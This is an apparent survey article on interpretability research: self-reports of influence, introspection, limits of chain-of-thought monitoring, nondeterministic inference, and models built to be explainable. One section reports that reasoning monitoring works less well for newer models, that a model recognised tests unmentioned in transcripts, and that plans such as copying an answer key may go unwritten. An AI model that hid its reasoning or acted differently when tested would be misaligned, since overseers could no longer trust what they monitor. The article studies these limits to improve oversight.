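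| Training | Balanced accuracy of the final statement | Omissions | False attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 100% | 1% |
| Acknowledge the influence in the reasoning | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| CREDIT with shuffled labels | 0.50 | 78% | 22% |
| CREDIT | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |

The shuffled labels show that learning the format was not enough. Telling the untrained model to name a source only if its answer would change without that source raised the score only to 0.51.

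Users could get part of this improvement themselves by assuming that the suggestion influenced any answer that matches it. That rule would score between 0.76 and 0.89, because models rarely give the suggested wrong answer without being influenced. The harder test covers only answers that match the suggestion, where the rule scores 0.5 by definition. On that test, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77, so the trained model does give users information they did not already have.

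The skill transferred only partly to kinds of source not used in training. Zhou and colleagues trained the models on user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. Qwen3-8B also improved on hints hidden in a question's metadata, from 0.51 to 0.75, but barely improved on notes in the system prompt. When they trained it on user suggestions alone, its score on tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53, mostly because it had learned to write "none" for any other source.

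The removal test is occlusion applied to a whole piece of information, and it also misses influence when the model has a backup source. If a model copies a fact from the user's message but also knows it already, the test counts the user's suggestion as non-influential. Zhou and colleagues say they measure dependence in behaviour, not what the network relied on internally, and they don't claim that CREDIT teaches introspection. A model could score well by learning which questions it tends to find hard, without any access to how it produced a particular answer. When the reasoning contained a draft of the final line, the final line contradicted that draft 26 percent of the time after training, up from 2 percent before.

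### Comparing a decision with the report about it

A correct report can have a different cause from the behaviour it describes. Carrying the one and combining two rough routes both give 95, so the answer doesn't show which method the model used. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for a sign inside the network that a report and a decision share a cause.

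They invented characters with hidden preferences, such as a Gregor Samsa who chooses washing machines by noise, price and three other attributes. They trained Qwen3-32B to make each character's choices without stating the preferences. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute. They call a report faithful if it matches the weights inferred from the model's choices, which is a looser definition than requiring it to match the model's computation.

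By step 1,000 of training, the model chose well. The weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

The researchers built 32 pairs of models from these two versions. For each pair, they trained one adapter, a small set of added weights, on the early version and another on the late version, teaching both models the same new character. All 64 models chose well, but only those built on the late version reported accurately. The researchers then used attribution patching with Integrated Gradients to score every part of each adapter twice, once for the decision and once for the report.

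If the two tasks use the same parts, the two lists of scores should point in similar directions, giving a high cosine similarity. Scores of (3, 1, 0) for a decision and (0, 1, 3) for a report have a similarity of only 0.1. The average similarity was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate models, the most important layer was the 38th for both tasks. In the others, it was the 38th for reports but the 49th for decisions, so the preferences behind their choices may have been stored too late in the network for the reporting mechanism to use.

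Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers ranked the adapter's weight matrices by their importance for one task, switched off all but the top few, and tested the model on the other task. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. In the second, they trained adapters in only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers of a smaller model, which forced the preferences into earlier layers and made the model's reports much more accurate.

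The method doesn't require anyone to understand the report, which could be in an unknown language or code. But it distinguishes accurate from inaccurate reporters better as groups than as individual models, because the two groups' similarity scores overlap. Atkinson and colleagues consider high similarity good evidence that a report is accurate, and low similarity weak evidence that it isn't. In the main comparison, all the accurate reporters came from one version of the model and all the inaccurate ones from another, so the 32 pairs are not fully independent. The preferences being reported were also weighted sums of five attributes, which are far simpler than most of what people would want a model to explain about itself.

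### How much the written reasoning reveals

Written reasoning may also reveal less in newer models other than Claude Mythos 5.2. Lindsey cites a report by OpenAI that monitoring GPT-6 Astra through its chain of thought works less well than it did for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still use what it writes, but readers can no longer assume that it had to write down every important step to solve the problem.

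Even a full transcript leaves out most of the computation. Tokens are the only input, so the transcript and the weights are enough to rerun each pass. But later positions use keys and values computed at earlier ones, which can carry results that never become words. Claude's planned rhyme was present at a line break, before Claude had written any of the next line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested in transcripts that never mention a test.

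The text is still worth reading because its sentences are inputs to every later pass, and the resampling experiments show that some of them change the answer. *Thought Branches* argues that resampling reveals useful structure even when the text is partly unfaithful. The reasoning can also contain information that the answer omits. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influence in its reasoning, those acknowledgments had a balanced accuracy of 0.74, while its final statements remained at chance.

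A written plan to copy an answer key is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the model had no such plan. Resampling can show whether a written plan affected the outcome. Researchers have to look at the model's activations or change its inputs to find a plan it never wrote down.

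## One prompt sent a thousand times: is the pass explained the pass that ran?

At temperature zero, a program always picks the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting to Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model, produced 80 different completions. The most common one came up only 78 times.

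All 1,000 completions began with the same 102 tokens, ending in "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", and more differences appeared later. To explain one of those eight answers, a researcher would normally run the prompt again and trace the new pass, which would probably lead to "Queens" instead.

### How other people's requests change a sum

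Computers round after each step of a calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

Language models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits, so the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If 1 comes second, neither small number is large enough on its own to change it, and the total stays at 1.

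A forward pass contains many sums with thousands of terms. Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the GPU divides up the work. In a large batch, each GPU core can compute whole sums by itself. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the program may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial results. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the logits slightly, even though no other user's text enters the calculation.

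This usually doesn't affect the answer, but it can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" had 43.91 percent in one run. In another run, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" had 46.64 percent. The chosen token becomes part of the input to every later pass, so the rest of the answer can differ too.

### Why thread timing is mostly not the cause

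Results for the same prompt look random to a single user because the number of other requests to the server keeps changing. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same answers. Yuan and colleagues give the more usual explanation, that a GPU runs many threads at once and adds their results in whatever order they finish. Some GPU routines do work this way, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that a language model's forward pass normally uses none of them. Multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same bits each time.

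Qwen3-8B can give different answers to the same prompt even when it processes one request at a time, as *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) found with the default attention routine on an H100 GPU. At the 280th step, one logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest change BF16 can represent for a number of that size, and this reversed the order of the top two tokens. Switching off the default routine made the runs identical. The experiment does not show whether thread timing caused the variation.

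### Routines that ignore the batch size

Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant routines for the three operations whose sums depend on the batch: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. These routines add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. An ordinary attention routine might divide 1,000 stored keys into four pieces of 250 or two of 500, depending on how many cores are free. The new routine always uses pieces of 256, plus a shorter last piece. With these routines, all 1,000 completions about Feynman were identical.

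The batch-invariant versions were slower. Generating 1,000 short answers with Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 with the first batch-invariant version. An improved attention routine reduced that to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34 percent for a version in SGLang, a program for serving language models. The slowdown can also affect other users. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed a reproducible answer cut the whole batch's throughput by 56 percent.

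The slowdown has since shrunk. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that many fast routines are already batch-invariant and that the variation comes from software switching between them. By controlling that choice, they kept the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing reproducible modes. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that batch-invariant routines can still give different results on different types of GPU, so a researcher who replays a prompt on other hardware may get a different answer.

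### Number formats and long answers

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., NeurIPS 2025) measured how much such changes affect test results. It ran four models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. It also compared BF16 with FP16 and FP32, which keep three and 16 more binary digits of precision than BF16, respectively. The table gives standard deviations across the 12 set-ups on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

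| Model | Format | Accuracy, percentage points | Answer length, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | BF16 | 9.15 | 9,190 |
| | FP16 | 5.74 | 5,990 |
| | FP32 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | BF16 | 1.71 | 211 |
| | FP16 | 0 | 48 |
| | FP32 | 0 | 0 |

Reasoning models write longer answers, so near-ties have more chances to occur. But the comparison exaggerates the difference in length, because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048. The accuracy figures are also volatile because each problem is worth 3.3 points. On the larger MATH500 test, the same reasoning model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of only about 1 point, even though over 90 percent of its answers diverged at some point.

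In FP32, only 2.2 percent of the MATH500 answers diverged. But Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* that serving models entirely in FP32 made each token take 4.2 to 13.1 times as long. That slowdown may be acceptable for studying one answer, but few companies would serve every user this way. An FP32 replay of an answer from a BF16 server is reproducible but can still differ from what the user received.

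### When a replay is close enough

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 and FP16 on the same hardware. For one small model, the two formats gave diverging answers to 59 of 100 arithmetic problems. At the first token where the answers differed, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the two logits were equal in BF16. At matched steps in answers that agreed, the median gap was about 5.9. Changing the format typically moved a logit by about 0.026, so it was very unlikely to reverse a lead of 5.9.

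How large a lead has to be depends on what the replay changes. Researchers who want to record attention weights often switch from a fast, fused attention routine to a textbook version that writes them out, and this switch can change the model's answer even if they edit nothing. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that it changed the top token on 8 percent of prompts in BF16. The largest change in any logit averaged 2.08, compared with less than 0.0001 in FP32.

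When two answers nearly tie, an attribution may be accurate and still fail to explain the choice. Suppose some parts of the network add 3.000 to the gap in favour of "Queens" and others subtract 2.999. In another batch, these totals might become 2.999 and 3.000. The two attributions would look almost the same, although the answers differ. The right explanation is that the two answers had almost equal scores and rounding determined which scored higher.

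Feeding the replay the tokens the user received, instead of letting the model generate new ones, helps with long answers. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested linear and small nonlinear probes while changing the batch size and number format. On the prompt, 0.076 percent of the probes' verdicts changed. At the 20th generated token, 12.9 percent changed when the two runs had produced different text, compared with 0.15 percent when the text had matched. Most of the instability therefore came from the changed text, not from rounding in the activations.

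A replay of the same tokens can differ from the original pass, because a server generates an answer one token at a time, while a replay usually processes the whole transcript at once. *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (2026) compared the two procedures on 200 partly written answers. In BF16, the stored keys and values differed by about 1.2 percent. When the model continued from them, 166 continuations and 49 final answers changed, but the number of correct answers rose only from 93 to 95. In FP32, no continuation changed.

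The activations for the existing text may therefore be close enough to explain, even if a single continuation from them is unreliable. Resampling a chain of thought is less affected by this problem because it compares the answers from about 100 continuations.

### When the router picks another expert

Small differences have larger effects in mixture-of-experts models, such as the one in the Feynman test. If the router scores two experts almost equally for a token but can use only one, rounding can determine which.

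*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two programs running the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the same weights. One program generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems, and the other processed the same tokens. About 10 percent of the router's choices differed, and 94 percent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Changing only the batch size would probably have a smaller effect.

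An explanation in terms of neurons could then include neurons that never ran when the user got the answer. Ma and colleagues addressed this by recording the experts chosen in the first run and forcing the second run to use them. This halved the average divergence between the two programs' token probabilities, bringing it close to that of a model without experts.

### Attributions at lower precision

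Researchers have measured the effect of precision on answers more often than on attributions, but some results are worrying for methods that use gradients. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) compared gradients in BF16 and FP32 for a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. On text prompts of about 2,260 tokens, the activations differed by only around 1 percent, but the gradients in the lowest 12 layers were almost unrelated, with a median cosine similarity of −0.13. On prompts of about 730 tokens, the median was 0.48.

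The study measured gradients, not attribution scores, but gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and attribution patching all use gradients to compute their scores. Two replays of the same prompt could produce the same next token but very different scores for the prompt's words. Activation patching should be less affected because it needs only forward passes.

FP32 does not fully solve this either. On image prompts, random noise of 0.01 percent in each layer's output broke most of the FP32 gradients. A gradient that sensitive is a poor guide to the effect of replacing a whole word, even if it is exactly reproducible. The problem also varies by model. On one set of prompts, gradients from Qwen3.8-27B had similarities of 0.67 to 0.93.

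Quantization makes a larger change by storing the weights themselves with fewer digits, often to fit a model onto a smaller device. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, compared heat maps before and after quantizing five image classifiers. They used Grad-CAM and LIME, which alters parts of an image at random and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. These are the average correlations between the old and new maps for two of the classifiers:

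| Classifier | Weights | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 8-bit | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| | 4-bit | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 8-bit | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| | 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.11 |

EfficientNet-B0 kept competitive accuracy at 8 bits, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the change in its maps. LIME's random alterations may account for some of the change, although the near-perfect agreement for DenseNet161 suggests that they need not have much effect. The new maps may also be correct, since the quantized network computes a slightly different function and may rely on different parts of the image.

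Learned features change as well. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), rounding Gemma 2 2B's weights to 6 bits degraded 48.7 percent of the features, though none were lost entirely. Feature labels from a full-precision model may therefore not fit a quantized version.

### The logits and the token drawn from them

The forward pass explains the logits, but above temperature zero the served token also depends on a random draw. Many programs make this draw by adding a random number gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T, to each logit ℓᵢ and taking the highest total:

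token = the i with the largest ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

In the textbook example, "all" had a logit of 1.2 and "the" had 0.9. At a temperature of 1, adding random numbers of 0.1 and 0.5 to these logits would give totals of 1.3 and 1.4, so the program would output "the" despite its lower logit.

The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone who has the seed can repeat the draw. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, recomputed served answers this way, and over 98 percent of the tokens matched. The rest can differ because rounding affects the logits, which can change the chosen token when the top totals of logit plus random number are nearly tied. Totals can be this close even when one token has a clear lead in logits.

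Software can also fail after the logits are computed, when the token is selected. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug from December 2024 in which its servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Some operations ran in 16-bit precision and others in 32-bit, so they ranked different tokens as the most probable. When this happened, an attribution for the top logit would have explained a token that the user did not receive.

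### What a server would have to log

Karvonen and colleagues specify the weights, number format, sampling settings and seed. Qi and colleagues also fix the hardware, software versions and shape of the batch. Together with the findings on long answers and routers, this suggests the following record:

| What to log | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Every token of the prompt and answer | One different token changes all later inputs |
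| Exact weights and number format | They determine the function and its rounding |
| Temperature, other sampling settings and seed | They determine the draw |
| GPU type, software versions and attention routine | They affect the order of additions |
| Batch size and padding, unless the routines are batch-invariant | They can also affect that order |
| How the server divided the text and reused its key-value cache | Processing it in other pieces can change the activations |
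| Experts chosen for each token and layer | Rounding can send a token elsewhere |

Logging the experts is practical. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a system for training language models, already records them along with the tokens and their probabilities.

Storing the activations would let a researcher check a replay directly, but they take up a lot of space. For Llama 3.1 8B, saving the residual stream after each of the 32 layers takes about 262 megabytes per thousand tokens. Karvonen and colleagues compress activations into short fingerprints by multiplying them by a random matrix. Comparing fingerprints from two tokens was enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly. A researcher could use a similar check to detect that a replay used the wrong version of a model, but a close match wouldn't prove that every near-tie had the same outcome in both runs.

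## Language models built to be explained

Even when a forward pass is replayed exactly, the network being examined was trained only to make good predictions. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations often fail for this reason, and that developers should train models to be explainable from the start. The nine authors work at the company Guide Labs. Julius Adebayo, who also led the weight-randomising tests of heat maps, supervised the project. The team trained a series of small models with and without built-in explanations, and then a larger one, Steerling-8B, with about 8 billion parameters.

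### Agreement and validity

Explanations added after training assume that the model uses the direction a probe finds, reacts sensibly to a blanked-out word, or writes reasoning that matches its computation. Ordinary training doesn't require any of these. Madsen and colleagues claim only that nothing guarantees such explanations are right, not that they are always wrong.

They set two conditions for a faithful attribution. An attribution satisfies *agreement* if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how much the output changes when someone intervenes on the model. It satisfies *validity* if the model's training included that kind of intervention.

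Suppose a model gives "bad" a logit of 5 after the prompt "The film was not good. Overall it was". To measure how much "not" mattered, a researcher replaces its embedding with zeros. The logit falls to 1, so "not" gets a score of 4. Anyone who repeats the replacement will see the same fall, so agreement is perfect. But the model never received an all-zero embedding in training, and the unfamiliar input may have caused part of the fall, as with grey patches in photographs.

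A model trained to fill in hidden words has a better replacement, a mask token that stands for an unknown word. It has learned that the hidden word in "The film was … good" could be "not", but also "very" or "really". If the logit of "bad" falls from 5 to 2 with the mask, the score of 3 measures the difference between having the word and not having it. This score differs from the earlier one only in being valid.

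Madsen and colleagues add three more conditions for a model to count as "inherently interpretable". The scored units must be part of the computation that produces the output, their descriptions must be accurate, and the units must account for a stated share of the prediction, with the remainder reported.

They also object that two training runs can produce equally accurate models with contradictory attributions. This matters to someone who wants to use a model to learn how the world works, but it isn't a flaw in an explanation of one forward pass, which concerns only the network that ran.

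### A layer of concepts before the logits

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. In training, a program replaces a random share of the tokens with mask tokens, and the model learns to predict the originals. To generate text, the model starts with a block of 64 mask tokens. Each forward pass gives probabilities for every masked position, the program fills in the position where the model is most confident, and the model runs again. Positions within a block can attend to each other in both directions but not to later blocks, so the program can still cache the keys and values of finished blocks.

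The transformer itself has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 entries. The new part, the concept module, comes after the last layer. It takes the final vector h and computes an activation between 0 and 1 for each of 33,732 "known" concepts, whose labels the researchers fixed before training, and 101,196 "unknown" ones, which had no labels in advance. Each concept has its own learned vector, Kᵢ or Uⱼ, and the module writes h as a sum:

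h = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ + ε

The remainder ε is whatever the concepts fail to capture. Multiplying by w, the unembedding row for a token, splits that token's logit in the same way:

logit = Σᵢ kᵢ(Kᵢ · w) + Σⱼ uⱼ(Uⱼ · w) + ε · w

Suppose the token is "goal", and a known concept for football has an activation of 0.9 and a dot product of 2 with w, so the concept contributes 1.8 to the logit. If the unknown concepts contribute 1.5 and the remainder −0.3, the logit is 3. The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts at a position, so the list of contributions is short enough to read.

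The concept scores come directly out of the forward pass, so no second model has to be trained afterwards. However, the sum is exact only because ε is defined as the remainder, like the error terms in Claude's attribution graphs. Removing the module from the finished model and sending h straight to the unembedding would give the same logits. The module also splits only the last vector, so it doesn't explain why the football concept was active. That depends on 32 ordinary transformer layers, and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make the whole model understandable.

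### Training the concepts

The labels came from a pipeline called Atlas. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and a program grouped the 14 million distinct tags into clusters, which a language model then named. A smaller model used the resulting list of concepts to label the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages.

Training minimises the sum of four losses:

- The *language loss* is the cross-entropy on the hidden tokens.
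- The *concept loss* compares the known concepts' activations with the labels. A label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which token, so the program combines the activations kₜ at the hidden positions into 1 − Πₜ(1 − kₜ). Activations of 0.5 and 0.2 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.
- The *reconstruction loss* trains the unknown concepts to reproduce the part of h that the correct known concepts leave over, which shrinks ε.
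- The *independence loss* penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that they don't represent the same information twice.

The program also drops the remainder at random during training so that the model can't rely on it too heavily. Sometimes it replaces the predicted known concepts with the labelled ones, because otherwise the language loss could push the activations to carry useful information unrelated to their labels.

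### What the scores account for

Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share of each logit by dividing the summed sizes of the known and unknown parts by the summed sizes of all three. In the "goal" example, this is (1.8 + 1.5) / (1.8 + 1.5 + 0.3), or 92 percent. Steerling-8B averaged 88 percent before instruction training and 89 percent after. These figures include the unknown concepts, so a model that used no labelled concepts could still score 100 percent.

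The researchers define an input token's score as the fall in the logit when a mask replaces that token, but they estimate it using Integrated Gradients, with the mask token's embedding as the baseline. A score from this method need not match the effect of masking that one token. The scores are also not fully valid, because the model was trained on both the mask and the word "not", but never on the points between their embeddings, where Integrated Gradients computes most of its gradients. Masking each token and rerunning the model would avoid both problems, but would require one extra pass per token.

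Steerling-8B also comes with a search tool that finds training passages similar to an output. Madsen and colleagues say that this similarity doesn't show that a passage influenced the model.

The best evidence for the validity condition is a failure of the researchers' own model. They expected that adding a concept's vector to the stream would make the model write about that concept. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts they tried never became active, however strongly they added the vector. The researchers traced this to the absence of such additions in training. They then trained the model to respond to these additions, in four short phases.

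A judge model scored the resulting texts from 0 to 2 on how clearly they expressed the concept and on how well they read. The extra stage of training that contained these phases raised steering's concept score from 1.07 to 1.25 and its quality score from 0.97 to 1.06. Naming the concept in the earlier model's prompt had scored 0.91 for concept and 1.59 for quality. On the combined measure, steering scored 1.15 after the extra training, about level with prompting at 1.16.

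### The cost in capability

Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The table compares it with open models of similar size, all from 2023 to early 2025. The averages cover seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the instruction-trained versions.

| Model | Base, average | Instruction-trained, average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
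| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model scores about 11 percent below the average of the others, though Madsen and colleagues point out that those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. After instruction training, the gap widens to 26 percent. Neither gap shows how much the design alone affects performance, because the models also differ in their data and training. An early version of Steerling-8B did worse on two benchmarks because its training hid too many tokens, a mistake unrelated to the concept module.

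For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained smaller next-token and diffusion models with and without the concept module, using backbones of 10 million to 5 billion parameters. For the next-token models, ten times as much compute lowered the best achievable loss by about 13 percent without the module and 15 percent with it. The difference is partly because the list of concepts is equally long at every size, which handicaps small models. The list takes up 89 percent of the smallest model's parameters but only 4 percent of Steerling-8B's.

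This is reasonable evidence that the penalty doesn't grow with scale in the range tested. But the ordinary models in the comparison used at most about 10²⁰ operations, and Steerling-8B used roughly 760 times as many. Its loss was also 0.11 higher than predicted from the small models, which means it typically gave the right token a probability about 10 percent lower than expected.

The researchers saw a more direct sign of lost accuracy when they removed the remainder from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Every logit then consisted entirely of concepts, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 percent, levelled off at about 31 percent instead of 36. They decided to keep the remainder, which leaves part of each prediction unexplained.

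### Weight-sparse transformers

Steerling's concept module leaves the transformer layers unchanged, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) changed the layers in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small GPT-2-style models at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and they kept fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which a person can follow.

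The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could still do the task with every other unit fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of circuits in ordinary models with a similar loss.

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works in two steps:

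1. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key, so the last position attends to the opening mark. It uses the other neuron as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the last position.

Suppose the head's score is 4 at the opening mark and 0 at five other tokens. Softmax gives the opening mark e⁴ / (e⁴ + 5), or 92 percent, of the attention. If the second neuron is 2 for a double mark and −2 for a single one, the head passes on about 1.8 or −1.8, and the sign determines which mark the model writes. The whole circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. Its main parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues hope someone could find such a circuit without knowing the task.

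Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and checks whether the average is above a threshold. This suggests that the model should make mistakes on long lists, because the extra tokens lower the average. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a previously unknown error is much stronger evidence for an explanation than reproducing the answers used to find it.

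It is still uncertain whether the pruned circuits match what the full models compute. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that they don't, and Gao and colleagues themselves say that fixing units at their averages is an imperfect test. However, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models, and this result doesn't depend only on a circuit pruned for one task.

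Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run, which is a much larger increase than Steerling's. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They studied three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

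### Building explanations in or adding them afterwards

One reason to explain existing models is that people already use them. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, a different model with readable concepts can't show why.

Explanations added afterwards can meet the two conditions more often than Madsen and colleagues suggest. For example, swapping the names in GPT-2's prompts is valid without any special training, and researchers have checked how well attribution patching agrees with real patches. Such swaps are harder to find for a word like "not" or for a whole paragraph, where a trained mask helps.

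Explanations from a second model fitted to a network's activations are less reliable, because the second model can match the network's outputs and still skip steps, as the transcoder did for the network with four inputs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports the same fault. Steerling avoids this error because its concepts are part of the model, but it explains only the final step. Weight-sparse models also expose the intermediate steps, but with drawbacks that few developers would accept. If ordinary neurons are as sparse a basis as learned features, as Arora and colleagues found, there is less reason to accept those drawbacks.

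Some methods fall between the two approaches. Madsen and colleagues cite earlier work that masked inputs while fine-tuning an existing model, which makes masked inputs valid without a new architecture. Gao and colleagues trained a weight-sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's unit for quotation mark type and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark rather than a double one. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect.

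*the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post about the OpenAI project, describes interpretable pretraining as "a downside of our approach", accepted because it makes the circuits so clean. On present evidence, weight sparsity seems best seen as a tool for learning what circuits look like. Training with masks is easier to recommend for models that people will use, because it makes a common kind of test meaningful with few apparent drawbacks. The case for the concept module depends on whether its labels are right.

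### Whether a concept has to mean what its label says

Steerling's architecture guarantees that a concept's score is arithmetically correct, but only the training losses connect the vector labelled "football" to football, and those losses are computed from imperfect labels. A judge model gave the labels that Atlas assigned to new passages an average rating of 2.94, on a scale where 3 meant "moderately present" and 5 meant central to the text.

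The researchers tested the names by showing participants only lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given label. Participants rated how well different names fitted each list, without knowing where the names came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other participants averaged 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less. This is good evidence that most of the names suit the labelled text, but the ratings don't show what the trained model's units represent.

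To test the units, the researchers took the tokens that each concept's vector promotes most and had a judge model rate how well they matched the concept's label. Steerling-8B averaged about 3.8 out of 5. In an experiment with a smaller model, the rating rose to about 3.7 when the program kept substituting the labelled concepts at least half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when it phased the substitution out during the main training run. The model's language ability was the same in both cases, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the difference.

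A concept can have a second meaning even if it is rated well. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. Its score would correctly predict the effect of changing its activation, and the tokens it promotes might all be about sport, but the label would leave out part of what the unit represents. The same can happen in weight-sparse models, where some units had a clear meaning on the task but not on all of the training text. Researchers could check the "sports" concept by changing only the gender of the athletes in a match report and seeing whether its activation changes.
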